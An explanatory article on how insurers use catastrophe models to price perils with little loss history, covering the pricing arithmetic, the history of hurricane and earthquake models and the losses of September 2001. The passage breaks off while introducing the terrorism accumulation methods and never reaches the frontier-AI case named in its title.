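# Catastrophe models for perils without loss history: terrorism insurance after 2001 and the case of frontier AI

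## How a catastrophe model turns possible events into a premium

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that assigns a yearly rate and a loss to each of many possible events, so that an insurer can estimate how much it may have to pay. Insurers use these models to price hurricane and earthquake cover, to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy, and to show regulators that they could survive a bad year. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, many insurers concluded that past claims alone were a poor guide to such perils. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, modelling firms offered similar simulations for terrorism, a peril with hardly any past claims. Insurers now face the same lack of history with harms from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. How well a simulation can replace the missing history depends on its inputs and on how insurers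 turn its output into a price.

### Where claims records run out

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 drivers, each with an independent 5% chance of a claim in any year. The insurer should expect 5,000 claims a year, and the actual count will rarely differ from that by more than about 140. After ten years it will have about 50,000 claims, enough to estimate the frequency to within about one percent. Pricing from history works only where data are plentiful and past events reliably predict future payments, according to a primer on catastrophe models that US state insurance regulators adopted in August 2025. The primer appears in *Executive (EX) Committee and Plenary, Aug. 13, 2025, Minutes* (2025) from the NAIC, the regulators' national association.

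The American Academy of Actuaries' *Treatment of Catastrophe Losses in Property/Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* defines a catastrophe as a relatively infrequent event that produces unusually large aggregate losses. It uses "contagion" for a lack of independence between the losses of different entities, a problem that car accidents mostly don't have. One storm can hit most of 100,000 houses on the same stretch of coast in a single night, so writing more policies there makes the worst loss bigger and does little to make the average loss per policy more stable.

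Suppose only three events can harm a portfolio: one with a yearly rate of 0.02 and a loss of $50m, one with a rate of 0.005 and a loss of $200m, and one with a rate of 0.001 and a loss of $500m. The average annual loss is $2.5m. If the events arrive independently at those constant average rates (Poisson arrivals), the portfolio has a 97.4% chance of getting through a year without a loss and a 77% chance of getting through ten. An insurer that priced from its own ten-year record would therefore most likely estimate the average annual loss at zero. If the $500m event fell within those ten years, the same method would give an estimate of at least $50m a year.

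The error can therefore go in either direction. The NAIC primer also notes that past hurricane losses may understate future costs after quiet years and overstate them after a big storm. Building codes and materials also change, so the damage from a storm decades ago is weak evidence of how the houses there now would fare. In June 2001 the American Academy of Actuaries described a general trend in catastrophe pricing away from long loss histories and toward models applied to current exposure, meaning the property, people or activities that an event could harm.

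### The parts of the model

The model starts with an event catalogue, a list of simulated events. NAIC's *Catastrophe Models (Property)* describes each event as having a strength, a location, a path and a yearly rate. The Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) says that catalogues usually contain tens or hundreds of thousands of events, and warns that these are not forecasts. Developers extend the historical record with physics and geology to include events that could happen but have not. Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, which documents an open modelling platform, calls this a bottom-up approach from scientific first principles, used because data on extreme losses are scarce. Some earthquake catalogues lower the rate for a fault that has just ruptured, because the rupture has released much of the stored energy. Terrorism catalogues also include a rate for each event,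 but most of these rates have to come from expert judgement.

The model's hazard component then calculates each event's local intensity, such as peak gust or flood depth, at every affected site, allowing for terrain. To estimate losses, the model also needs the insurer's exposure, which includes the addresses, construction types, ages and insured values of the properties it covers. If the insurer has only a postcode for a property, the software spreads the value over the area or assumes a typical building. This matters little for some perils but a great deal for flood and wildfire, because their danger changes over short distances. Insurers also use the exposure file to find their accumulation, the amount they could lose in a single event that hits many of their policies.

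The vulnerability part of the model uses a damage function to estimate, for each type of building, the share of its value that a given wind speed or ground motion destroys. The modelling firm RMS states this share as an average, because buildings of the same type respond differently to the same force. The model applies financial terms last. Deductibles leave part of the loss with the owner, limits cap what the insurer pays, and reinsurance passes some of the insurer's share to reinsurers.

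The $200m event in the example might arise when a storm hits buildings that the insurer covers for a total of $1bn. At the storm's wind speeds, the damage functions give average damage of 24% of value, or $240m. The owners bear $40m of that through deductibles, and the insurer owes the remaining $200m. An error of a few percentage points in the damage function would change this figure, as would an error in the policy data. The Actuaries Institute in Australia tells its members that they may need judgement in preparing the data, running the analysis and interpreting the output.

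### From the catalogue to a price

Once every event has a rate *r* and a loss *L*, the average annual loss is the sum of rate times loss over the whole catalogue:

Average annual loss = Σ *r* × *L*

In the example that is $1m from the $50m event, $1m from the $200m event and $0.5m from the $500m event. Some models list simulated years instead of rates, and there the user adds up all the losses and divides by the number of years. Homer and Li (2017), in *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, set out both formats and give the standard deviation of a year's losses under Poisson arrivals. With *s* for the spread of the loss if the event occurs, it is

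Standard deviation = √( Σ *r* × (*L*² + *s*²) )

With fixed losses, *s* is zero and the standard deviation in the example is the square root of 500, or about $22.4m, nine times the average annual loss. If each loss had a spread equal to its mean, the average annual loss would stay at $2.5m, but the standard deviation would rise to $31.6m.

An exceedance probability curve shows the chance that losses in a year exceed each given amount. Homer and Li separate two versions. The occurrence curve concerns the largest single event of the year, and the aggregate curve concerns the year's total. They differ only when two or more events can strike in one year, which in the example happens about once in 3,000 years, so one curve will do. If *R*(*x*) is the combined rate of all events with losses above *x*, then

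Chance of exceeding *x* in a year = 1 − e^(−*R*(*x*))

Return period = 1 ÷ chance of exceeding *x*

| Loss | Yearly rate | Rate × loss | Rate × loss² (in $m squared) | Chance per year of a loss at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50m | 0.02 | $1.0m | 50 | 2.57% | 39 years |
| $200m | 0.005 | $1.0m | 200 | 0.60% | 167 years |
| $500m | 0.001 | $0.5m | 250 | 0.10% | 1,000 years |

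The return period in the top row is 39 years rather than 50 because the two larger events also count toward it. A return period is an average, so a 167-year loss can happen twice in a decade. Rating agencies use this curve to assess how much capital an insurer needs. Homer and Li report that AM Best, which grades insurers' financial strength, asks for the 100-year loss from wind and the 250-year loss from earthquake. In the example, those figures would be $50m and $200m, and neither would reflect the $500m event.

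The average annual loss is the catastrophe part of the loss cost, the part of a premium meant to pay claims. A premium has to cover more than that. *Homeowners Ratemaking Revisited*, a paper on modelled hurricane rates, cites the actuarial profession's principle that a rate estimates expected future costs and provides for all the costs of transferring the risk. Hence

Premium = expected loss + risk load + expenses

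The risk load compensates the insurer for holding capital against bad years and for uncertainty about the model. Actuaries often set it as a fraction of the standard deviation. Verisk's *AIR Spreadsheets to Analytics* (2020), training slides from the company behind the AIR models, calls this "mean plus K standard deviations" and says a load of 20% was once common in reinsurance. In the example, a load of one tenth of the standard deviation adds $2.24m to the mean loss of $2.5m, nearly doubling the price to $4.74m. If expenses take a fifth of the premium, the customer pays about $5.9m.

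*Competitive Market Equilibrium Risk Load Formula* considers an insurer that must add capital for each contract it takes on and wants the best return on that capital. It bases the load on the standard deviation because it follows Kreps in assuming that the capital is proportional to the standard deviation of the insurer's total losses. An insurer that covered only the example portfolio, and held $500m to be sure of paying, would need $50m a year to give its investors a 10% return. A load of $2.24m can therefore be enough only for an insurer with many unrelated portfolios, all backed by the same capital. The $500m event, the rarest, also has far more effect on the load than on the expected loss, since it accounts for a fifth of the expected loss and half of the variance (the square of the standard deviation).

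Real model output is lopsided in the same way. An earthquake study by RMS (2017) for California's workers' compensation rating bureau estimated an average loss of $29m a year, a 1-in-100-year loss of $300m and a 1-in-250-year loss of $1.4bn. The average came to half a cent per $100 of payroll, or $2.52 per full-time worker. That charge does not cover the capital needed for a $1.4bn year. A hurricane summary from NCJUA-NCIUA, North Carolina's property insurance pools, gives an average annual loss of about $420m at the start of 2024, a standard deviation of about $1.46bn and a premium of about $598m. Adding a load of one tenth of the standard deviation to the average loss would bring the pools' cost to about $566m before expenses.

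### Randomness and ignorance

The arithmetic so far assumes that the rates are known. Suppose specialists agree on the three events but would accept rates three times as high or a third as high.

| Yearly rates | Average annual loss | Standard deviation | Price before expenses, with a load of one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the central rates | $0.83m | $12.9m | $2.1m |
| Central rates | $2.5m | $22.4m | $4.7m |
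| Three times the central rates | $7.5m | $38.7m | $11.4m |

The highest expected loss is now nine times the lowest, and the highest price is more than five times the lowest. Weighting the three rows equally gives an expected loss of $3.6m and a price of $6.3m, a third above the central price, because tripling the rates adds more than dividing them by three takes away. An insurer that allows for its uncertainty about the rates therefore charges more, even when it has no reason to think the central rates are too low.

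The standard deviation in each row measures the randomness in which events strike in a given year, assuming the rates are right. The distance between the rows measures ignorance about the model. AIR Worldwide's *Modeling Fundamentals FAQs on Average Annual Loss* gives the example of a fault that ruptures exactly once every 500 years and causes $1m of damage each time. The fault's loss curve is known with certainty, but its standard deviation is very high. The size of the standard deviation therefore doesn't show how good a model is. An analyst can compute a small one to several decimal places from rates that are badly wrong.

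Insurers can diversify randomness away. If a company writes a hundred unrelated portfolios like the one in the example, and the central rates are right, the standard deviation of its average loss per portfolio falls from $22.4m to about $2.2m. Uncertainty about the rates themselves does not shrink this way when the company prices all hundred with the same model. If the true rates are three times the central ones, the company collects $4.7m for each portfolio (leaving expenses aside) and pays out $7.5m on average. The total shortfall is about $276m a year, and writing more such portfolios would increase it.

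Better evidence reduces ignorance, but evidence about rare events builds up slowly. The chance of ten years without a loss is 46% under the tripled rates and 92% under the lowest ones, so a decade without a loss only doubles the odds in favour of the lowest rates over the tripled ones. For the $500m event alone, such a decade shifts the odds by less than 3%.

Simulating more years does not make the rates more accurate either. Reiss (2018), writing for AIR Worldwide, argues that tens of thousands of simulated years lend rates more credibility than a short record could. She has a point about the noise in a short record. Ten thousand simulated years of the example would contain roughly 200, 50 and 10 occurrences of the three events and would typically reproduce the $2.5m to within a tenth. But a simulation would reproduce the results of wrong rates just as closely, because it uses whatever rates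 someone put into it. It also leaves out any event that the developers left out. Without the $500m event, the example's price drops by a quarter, to $3.6m, and nothing in the output would look odd.

How much this matters varies by peril and place. AIR Worldwide finds that losses rarer than 1 in 500 years make up about 15% of the average annual loss from earthquakes in California, and more than 80% in the New Madrid zone of the central United States. Most of the expected loss in New Madrid therefore comes from events too rare for any claims record to confirm.

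### When a model is credible enough to move premiums

Actuaries use "credibility" to mean the weight, from zero to one, that they give an estimate when averaging it with another. If an underwriter would charge $10m for the example portfolio on judgement, before expenses, and the model gives $4.7m, a weight of one half on the model makes the charge $7.4m. With zero weight, the charge stays at $10m, however often the underwriter consults the model for other purposes. A model is credible enough to move premiums when its weight makes customers pay noticeably more or less than they would have paid without it. *Pricing Earthquake Exposure Using Modeling* (Werland and Pitts, 1997) already considered what to do with modelled results that are "less than fully credible".

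Insurers still use many models that fall short of this. For severe convective storms (hail, tornadoes and violent straight-line winds), the models had missed part of the risk, and insurers tended to set rates from past losses instead, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026). A reinsurance broker's slides, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Intro to Catastrophe Modeling* (2019), report that insurers use probabilistic results less often for workers' compensation, life and accident cover, where the uncertainty is greater, and commonly rely on accumulations. An insurer can use accumulations to cap what it might lose in one place without trusting any estimate of how often losses will occur. Setting a price requires more trust in the model, and that trust depends mostly on five tests. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 38* (2021),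 which covers models of terrorism and pandemics as well as natural perils, supports the first three.

1. Independent models agree. The standard suggests comparing a model's output with that of alternatives. Agreement is never complete even for familiar perils: Homer and Li write of a "wide range" of results on the market, and Florida's hurricane fund averages five models when it sets rates. An average can absorb moderate differences, but it hides more than it settles when the answers lie nine to one apart, as in the table of uncertain rates. Shared inputs also weaken the evidence. US earthquake models draw on the same national hazard model from the Geological Survey, so part of their agreement is agreement with one source.

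2. Results can be checked against outcomes or near misses. Nobody can verify a 1-in-1,000-year loss directly, but a modest storm tests the link from wind speed to damage, and an event that stopped just short of causing a loss says something about rates. Verisk's *About Catastrophe Models* claims that the company verifies every component against data from historical events. That is a vendor's account of its own product, and it presupposes a peril with events to check against.

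3. Results are stable under reasonable changes of input. Some movement is right, since a stronger roof ought to lower the loss. The worry is a price that swings on choices for which nobody can give a good reason. The NAIC primer records that a new version of the same model can change results dramatically, in total or for a single county. Maryland asks insurers which optional parts of a model they switched off, for instance demand surge, the rise in repair costs that follows a disaster, and which inputs affect the result most.

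4. The model separates safer from less safe policyholders. Spread the example's $2.5m over 10,000 buildings and each owes $250 of expected loss. If a model can show that half the buildings suffer twice the damage of the rest, the fair charges are $333 and $167, and an insurer that still asks everyone for $250 will lose the safer owners to a competitor. Property models do this through damage functions that respond to such things as roof-to-wall connections and protected windows. A model that yields only a total can raise or lower everyone's premium together, but it gives no policyholder a reason to become safer.

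5. Providers of capital and rate regulators accept the model. Reinsurers and rating agencies influence how much capital an insurer needs behind a policy, and in many US states a regulator reviews the rate. Hawaii keeps a list of approved hurricane models, and insurers there cannot use an updated version until it is on the list. California has always let insurers use wildfire models to divide the premium among policyholders, yet it required them to derive the overall level from past losses until regulations of December 2024 opened that to models too.

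## How natural-catastrophe models gained insurers' trust

Few insurers used hurricane and earthquake models when modelling firms began to sell them in the late 1980s. Grossi, Dong and Boissonnade (2008), in *Evolution of Earthquake Risk Modeling*, estimate that 10% to 12% of property insurers used such models in March 1994 and 90% in 2008. All three worked for RMS, one of the firms selling the models. Between 1994 and 2008, insurers suffered losses far larger than their older methods had estimated, and modellers obtained the claims data they needed to correct their models.

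### Pins, premiums and smoothed losses

After great fires in several American cities in the 1800s, insurers marked the buildings they covered with pins on wall maps, so that underwriters could refuse more business on a crowded block. This controlled accumulation without an estimate of how often fires broke out. Mathewson (2001), in *From Pin Maps to the World Wide Web*, recalls that insurers extended the practice to windstorms in the 1930s but had nearly abandoned it by the 1960s, because it was slow and costly and severe catastrophes had been scarce. Karen Clark, who built one of the first catastrophe models, explains in Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that before models, insurers estimated potential losses with rough rules based on premium income. Reinsurers often knew only the insured values in each state. A member of the reinsurance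 broker Aon remembers county figures as "crazy granular" for the time, in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022).

Many insurers set prices using loss costs published by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which pools insurers' statistics. ISO smoothed the loss record by removing losses above a threshold and adding back a long-run average of the excess. *Incorporating a Hurricane Model into Property Ratemaking*, by Burger, Fitzgerald and colleagues, explains why ISO stopped doing this for hurricanes. Its homeowners data began around 1960, and the years from 1960 to 1994 included only 17 of the 61 intense hurricanes (category 3 or higher) that had struck the United States since 1900. That is about one every two years, compared with three every four years before 1960. Population density on the South Atlantic coast had meanwhile more than doubled, so claims from old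 storms understated what the same storms would now cost. The method's loss costs also jumped in South Carolina after Hurricane Hugo and in Florida after Hurricane Andrew, although neither storm had changed the chance of another. Bradshaw and Homan, actuaries at ITT Hartford, called the reliance on each state's own loss history the procedure's "major flaw".

### The first commercial models

In *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, Clark (1986), then at the insurer Commercial Union, proposed simulating storms instead of averaging past losses. She started from the 113 hurricanes that made landfall in the United States between 1900 and 1985. She fitted one distribution to the number of storms per year and others to their central pressure, size, forward speed and direction. She smoothed the landfall counts along the coast so that a stretch with no recorded storm could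 still have one in the simulation. Meteorologists set the outer limits of the storm variables, "somewhat subjectively" in her words. The program then generated 2,000 years of storms, calculated winds by zip code and applied damage factors from engineering studies. For a hypothetical insurer with $7.2bn of insured property, the model estimated an expected loss of $9m a year and a 1-in-100-year loss of $118m.

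Clark produced the first hurricane model on the market in 1987, working with the reinsurance broker E.W. Blanch, and founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) the same year. RMS began at Stanford University in 1988. EQE International of Oakland, California, sold a third family of models under the name EQECAT. By 1999 RMS had half the market, according to a TowerGroup study cited in Insurance Journal (2002).

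The firms' methods for building catalogues varied. For the RMS hurricane model that ISO adopted, the developers chose six values of central pressure, three of forward speed and three of track angle for each of 31 coastal segments. They ran each of the 54 combinations from four landfall points in each segment, which produced 6,696 storms, each with its own probability.

Early earthquake models relied heavily on expert opinion. In a 1985 report by the Applied Technology Council, 71 earthquake engineers gave low, best and high estimates of the damage that seven levels of shaking would do to 78 types of structure. This method, called expert elicitation, is a structured way of obtaining and combining specialists' judgements. Grossi and colleagues confirm that developers put the estimates into their first software.

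Clark conceded that there were "no actual data to compare to the model output", but she argued that modellers could test each assumption separately and that insurers had no good alternative. ISO reasoned similarly a decade later. It gave modelled hurricane losses full credibility, a weight of one, partly because the model drew on a century of weather records and partly because ISO had no other estimate to average them with. A weight of one can reflect a lack of alternatives as much as confidence in the model.

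### Andrew and Northridge

Hurricane Hugo and the Loma Prieta earthquake, both in 1989, changed little. Mathewson recalls that reinsurance stayed cheap and that insurers used models mainly as a benchmark when negotiating its price.

Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on 24 August 1992, and within hours Applied Insurance Research (AIR) faxed its clients an estimate of $13bn for the whole industry's loss. AIR's founder, Karen Clark, told Insurance Journal's *The Phones Started Ringing Right Away* (2022) that one client bet her five pounds the loss would not exceed $6bn. AIR's estimate was 16% below the final count of $15.5bn, and the client's limit was 61% below it.

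AIR knew the storm's track and strength when it made the estimate, so the comparison tested the exposure data and the damage functions but not the yearly rate of such storms. Churney and Ma (2012), writing for AIR, point out that the firm's catalogue already contained Florida hurricanes costing more than $40bn, but one $15.5bn storm provides very little evidence of how often a $40bn storm should occur.

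At least 11 insurers failed. Investors put more than $4bn into twelve new reinsurers before the end of 1993, and the new companies in Bermuda used models to set prices and decide whether to offer cover. The rating agency AM Best also began to consider modelled losses. Even insurers that doubted the models now needed one to buy reinsurance and keep their ratings. Providers of capital had accepted the models before anyone could have checked the models' rates for large events.

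The Northridge earthquake, which struck Los Angeles in January 1994, similarly weakened the case for using claims history to estimate earthquake risk. According to Grossi and colleagues, losses in California from 1970 to 1994 came to 207% of premiums with Northridge and 26% without it. Insurers had estimated their worst case by adding up exposure across the Los Angeles basin, assuming that 80% of it was commercial, but homes accounted for 60% of the insured loss. Northridge also posed a problem for modellers, because it struck on a fault that nobody had known about, and a catalogue made only from known faults would have missed it.

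### From small earthquakes to large ones

Modellers allow for unknown faults by spreading earthquakes over whole areas, at rates that they infer from small earthquakes. For this they use a relation that the seismologists Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter published in 1944, and that terrorism modellers later borrowed:

log₁₀ *N* = *a* − *b* × *M*

Here *N* is the number of earthquakes per year of magnitude *M* or greater, *a* reflects how active the region is, and *b* sets how fast *N* falls as magnitude rises. In most regions *b* is close to 1, so earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each whole step in magnitude.

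Suppose that in 50 years a region's instruments have recorded 100 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more, or two a year, and none as large as 7.5. With *b* at 1, *a* is 5.3. At magnitude 7.5 the logarithm of *N* is then 5.3 − 7.5 = −2.2, which gives a rate of 0.0063 a year, or one such earthquake in about 158 years. The estimate reaches three times further than the record. It also depends heavily on *b*, which a hundred earthquakes determine only to within about 0.1:

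| *b* | Expected earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more in 50 years | Yearly rate at magnitude 7.5 or more | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 0.0112 | 89 years |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.0063 | 158 years |
| 1.1 | 8 | 0.0036 | 281 years |

Random variation alone could produce 8 or 13 earthquakes where the long-run average is 10, so the record is not enough to distinguish the three rows. But if each earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more cost insurers $10bn, their contribution to the average annual loss would range from $36m to $112m, depending on the row. Counting earthquakes down to magnitude 4 would increase the sample to about 1,000 and reduce the error in *b* to about 0.03.

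The formula does not show where the line should end. A fault's size limits the earthquake it can produce, and if geologists judge that no fault in the region can exceed magnitude 7.3, the estimated rate at 7.5 falls to zero. Some faults may also produce large earthquakes more often than the line implies. The extrapolation is defensible because seismologists can check it against data from elsewhere. Worldwide, there are roughly 15 earthquakes a year of magnitude 7 or more and about one of magnitude 8 or more, so the combined records of many regions include the large events that a single region's record lacks.

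Wind modellers have no equally simple formula and rely more on physics. Georgiadis, Daniell and Brocklehurst describe in *The evolving face of cat models* how European windstorm models of the mid-1990s generated tens of thousands of years of storms by statistical sampling from 30 to 50 years of records. Developers then turned to weather-forecasting models, which solve equations for the motion of the atmosphere and can produce up to 50 possible versions of one historical storm. These versions still resembled the original storm. Global climate models avoid this limit by simulating decades or centuries of weather, including kinds of storm missing from the record. Their grid cells are about 200km wide, however, so modellers have to add finer detail to the results, which they can calibrate against recorded gusts.

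Some firms now use generative AI to produce such events more cheaply. Fathom, a subsidiary of the reinsurer Swiss Re, trained a system on about 1,000 years of climate simulations and used it to generate tens of thousands more. According to The Decoder's *Insurers turn to generative AI for catastrophe modeling*, Fathom's scientific director warns that these techniques can produce events that look plausible but break the laws of physics.

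### Engineers, claims adjusters and Florida's reviewers

Engineers can test a roof fastening or calculate the load on a frame without waiting for a storm. Such work gave the early damage functions some support, but the Northridge earthquake showed that it was incomplete. Welds failed in about 2,000 steel-framed buildings, and garages and other outbuildings proved twice as valuable and twice as vulnerable as insurers had assumed. Modellers then used the claims to recalibrate their damage functions and add causes of loss such as leaking sprinklers.

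Hurricanes provide this kind of correction more often. About 1.6 a year struck the US mainland between 1899 and 1994, according to Burger and colleagues. In slides for actuaries, AIR Worldwide (2012) compared modelled losses with observed claims separately for buildings, contents and living expenses. This would reveal an error that affected only contents, for example, even if the total was right. The slides also compared AIR's estimates for individual hurricanes from 1992 to 2011 with the industry's final losses.

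Outsiders also examine the models. In 1995 Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, which decides whether hurricane models are fit for use in insurers' rate filings. It publishes standards for meteorology, statistics, engineering, actuarial method and software, and sends specialists to a modeling firm's offices to inspect material the firm keeps from competitors. John Rollins, chief actuary at Florida Farm Bureau, called the state's standards "rigorous" in Insurance Journal (2004).

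RMS came into conflict with this system after it changed its hurricane rates in March 2006. *Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010) recounts that RMS brought together four scientists a few weeks after Hurricane Katrina, then replaced the long-term average with a forecast for the next five years. The Consumer Federation of America complained that forecasts of this type, from RMS and others, had raised loss costs by up to 90% in some areas. According to Claims Journal's *RMS Defends ‘Near Term’ Hurricane Model, Denies Collusion* (2007), RMS replied that Atlantic hurricanes had been more active since 1995 and would remain so for at least another ten years. Georgia and Florida rejected such forecasts, and RMS withdrew its version from Florida, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Withdraws Five-Year Hurricane Model from Florida* (2007). Insurers in other states could continue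 to use it.

No hurricane of category 3 or higher then struck the US mainland from 2006 through 2010. At the 1900 to 1994 average of 0.64 a year, the chance of five years without one is about 4%; at a rate 50% higher, it is 0.8%. The quiet years were unlikely at either rate, but they shifted the odds towards the old average by a factor of about five, so even five years of national data can be informative about hurricane frequency.

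### Katrina and the gaps between models

Hurricane Katrina, in August 2005, cost insurers about $40bn. The levees around New Orleans failed and more than 80% of the metropolitan area flooded. Modelled losses included direct damage from wind and storm surge, but not the mould that spread through buildings after the levees broke. Models also often omitted the effects of power failures away from the insured site. Hurricane Andrew had been mainly a wind storm, so the models' good result in 1992 did not show that they could estimate losses from a chain of failures like Katrina's.

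RMS responded with methods for modeling what it called loss amplification, in which shortages of builders delay repairs, wet buildings deteriorate and businesses close because of damage elsewhere. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) attributes 10% of the global average annual loss to one such effect, demand surge, and says it could raise costs by 23% after a 1-in-100-year hurricane in the United States.

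Modelling firms still disagree about the losses from storms they know well. According to Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026), RMS and Verisk estimate that a repeat of Hurricane Andrew on the same track would now cost insurers about $100bn, while Karen Clark & Company estimates $70bn. These estimates assume the storm happens, so the $30bn gap excludes any disagreement about how often such storms occur. If Karen Clark & Company also put the storm's annual frequency 30% below its rivals' figure, the storm would add about half as much to its estimate of average annual loss as to theirs.

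### More property or a different model

A single firm's estimates also change over time. Verisk, AIR's owner, put the average annual insured loss from the natural perils it models at $59bn in its 2012 report and $171bn in its 2026 report. The older figure is in 2012 dollars and includes crop losses. Verisk attributes the increase to the more than 20 countries and regions it has added since then, its revised view of the hazards, and growth in the amount and price of insured property, but does not say how much each contributed.

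Verisk calculates that exposure grew by 7.0% a year from 2021 to 2025, with new construction contributing 2.8 percentage points and rising prices 4.2. The table shows roughly how much of each year's rise remains after accounting for growth at that rate.

| Report year | Average annual loss | Previous year's figure plus 7% | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $87bn | | |
| 2022 | $100bn | $93bn | $7bn |
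| 2023 | $109bn | $107bn | $2bn |
| 2024 | $120bn | $117bn | $3bn |
| 2025 | $152bn | $128bn | $24bn |
| 2026 | $171bn | $163bn | $8bn |

Over the five years, growth in exposure would have raised the figure from $87bn to $122bn. The other $49bn, more than half of the increase, must come mostly from revised models and wider coverage. The split is approximate, because 7% is an average across countries and growth differed from year to year. If revisions explain all of the rise in the 2025 figure beyond exposure growth, the modelled loss on unchanged property rose by about 18% in one year. Clark acknowledges that insurers have not always welcomed such revisions, because modelling firms did not always explain them well enough.

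Growth of 7% a year since 2012 would have brought $59bn only to $152bn. As a second check, Churney and Ma gave AIR's 2012 estimate for a repeat of Andrew as $56.7bn. The present estimate of $100bn is 1.8 times as high, while the global average annual loss is 2.9 times as high. Because the storm is fixed, its comparison excludes new countries and changes in storm rates. It mainly captures the growth of property in south Florida, although revised damage functions affect it too.

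Actual insured losses averaged $134bn a year in the ten years to 2025, after Verisk adjusted them for inflation and exposure, which is 22% below the modelled average. A few very bad years account for much of the long-run average catastrophe loss, so the shortfall is consistent with either an accurate model or one whose estimates are somewhat too high.

### The pull towards convenient estimates

Insurers can choose among several models, and no decisive test shows which is best, so they can pick the one whose estimate they prefer. According to The Decoder, an unnamed modeller told the Financial Times that insurers "will generally purchase the model that allows them to do more business", meaning the one with the lower loss estimate. This is only one person's remark, but insurers do have that incentive, because a lower estimate supports a lower price and reduces the capital they appear to need.

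Insurers have a reason to prefer high loss estimates when they want a regulator to approve a higher rate. JLC's *Insurance Industry Relies on Flawed Models to Set Rates* reports that the Sarasota Herald-Tribune found several Florida insurers seeking increases based on models that left out loss-reducing details such as roof shape. The more general danger is therefore that the buyer picks the model after seeing the result, whether the buyer wants a low estimate or a high one.

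Several checks discourage insurers from choosing a model because its loss estimates are low. Reinsurers make their own estimates, and the insurer still has to pay their price. Rating agencies ask for modelled losses, and Florida limits the choice to models that have passed its review. These checks are weaker where everyone relies on the same modelling firm. Claims also expose underpricing, because an insurer that charges too little for a peril that strikes every few years will soon lose money on it. For rarer perils, this correction may come too late. Clark warned in 1986 that, as years pass without a catastrophe, insurers may compete for business in dangerous areas until the catastrophe part of the premium disappears.

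### Which supports need frequent events

Checking models against claims depends most on how often events occur. The United States has about eight hurricane landfalls every five years, each damaging thousands of buildings, so a modeller who has the wrong damage function for tiled roofs will see the error in the claims. The Gutenberg-Richter line also requires frequent events, though these can be small, and grounds for thinking that small and large earthquakes follow the same rule. Florida's reviewers need a record of past landfalls to compare with simulated ones. An insurer that underprices is harmed quickly only if losses come quickly.

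Other reasons to trust a catastrophe model do not depend on frequent events. Engineers can load a wall until it fails. An insurer can correct its addresses and building values, and a regulator can inspect the software and demand a written reason for each assumption. This work can show what an event would cost and whether the program does what its makers claim, but it cannot establish the event's yearly rate. Physics comes closest to doing so, because a climate model generates storms at its own frequency, but modellers still check that frequency against past weather.

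## Estimating what a terrorist attack would cost

A terrorism model has to estimate how often attacks occur and what each one would cost. Modellers could borrow more from natural-catastrophe models for the cost than for the frequency, because the damage an explosion does to a building depends on the building's frame and its distance from the blast, whatever the attacker's motive.

### The losses of 11 September 2001

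Most of the insured loss from the 2001 attacks arose at the World Trade Center, according to RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a white paper of about 2013. The site covers about 16 acres, the area of a circle with a radius of only 144m. Past claims were a poor guide to a loss of this size. An earlier bomb in the World Trade Center's garage cost insurers $800m in property damage and business interruption, in 2005 dollars, according to Mitchell and Silke's *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (2023). The 2001 attacks cost them $21bn on the same measure, 26 times as much.

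The claims also fell on many lines of insurance at once. The Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, attributed $11bn of its first full estimate to business interruption, $10bn to liability, $9.5bn to property damage, $3.5bn to aviation liability, $2.7bn to life insurance and $2bn to workers' compensation, according to Canadian Underwriter. Hartwig (2002) wrote in *September 11, 2001* that life, disability and workers' compensation insurers had never had a catastrophic loss before. An insurer could have covered a building, a tenant's income and the tenant's staff as three separate risks. Reinsurers eventually paid about two thirds of the total, according to Claims Journal (2009).

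Published totals range from about $17bn to $60bn, mainly for three reasons. One is that some totals cover fewer lines of insurance. Verisk gives an early ISO estimate of $16.6bn, and Insurance Journal gives a revised ISO estimate, from June 2002, of $20.3bn for New York. Both cover only property damage and related lines such as business interruption. The same items in the institute's breakdown add up to $20.5bn, close to ISO's revised figure.

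In September 2002 the Insurance Information Institute predicted that insurers would ultimately pay $40.2bn for the September 11 attacks, as Insurance Journal reported, but a later paper from the institute gives $32.5bn. Lower liability estimates probably explain most of the drop. The institute first estimated liability at 25% of the total, but a later breakdown, cited in the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), puts it at 12%, or about $3.9bn.

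Inflation accounts for the highest figures. The $32.5bn is equivalent to $40bn in 2010 dollars, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Reauthorization of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002* gives about $60bn in 2025 dollars. A figure of $40bn can therefore be either a forecast made in 2002 or the $32.5bn loss in 2010 dollars. Anyone testing a model against the attacks has to match the lines of insurance and the price level first, since a property model that produced $40bn in 2001 dollars would overstate the property loss by a factor of two.

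### Finding the worst cluster

Accumulation analysis finds the small area in which an insurer has the most to lose, counting only what the insurer would owe under its policies. It needs neither an attack rate nor a damage function. Insurers usually use a circle with a radius of 250m, about three times the size of the World Trade Center site, but some use circles of 50m or 100m, or whole postcodes.

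Mitchell and Silke compare two ways of placing the circles. RMS's software lays a grid of circles over the portfolio and adds up the insured value in each. The circles cannot overlap, so there are gaps between them. Two other models, Touchstone from AIR and Sunstone from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, use a geometric search:

1. Draw a 250m circle around every building.
2. Find where the circles overlap. Any point inside four of them is within 250m of four buildings.
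3. Centre a new circle on the average position of those buildings and add up the value inside it.
4. Report the new circles with the highest totals.

Suppose an insurer covers five buildings. The insured value of each includes the structure, the tenants' lost income and the benefits owed to people who work there. The circles on the grid are centred 500m apart in each direction, with one at 0 east, 0 north.

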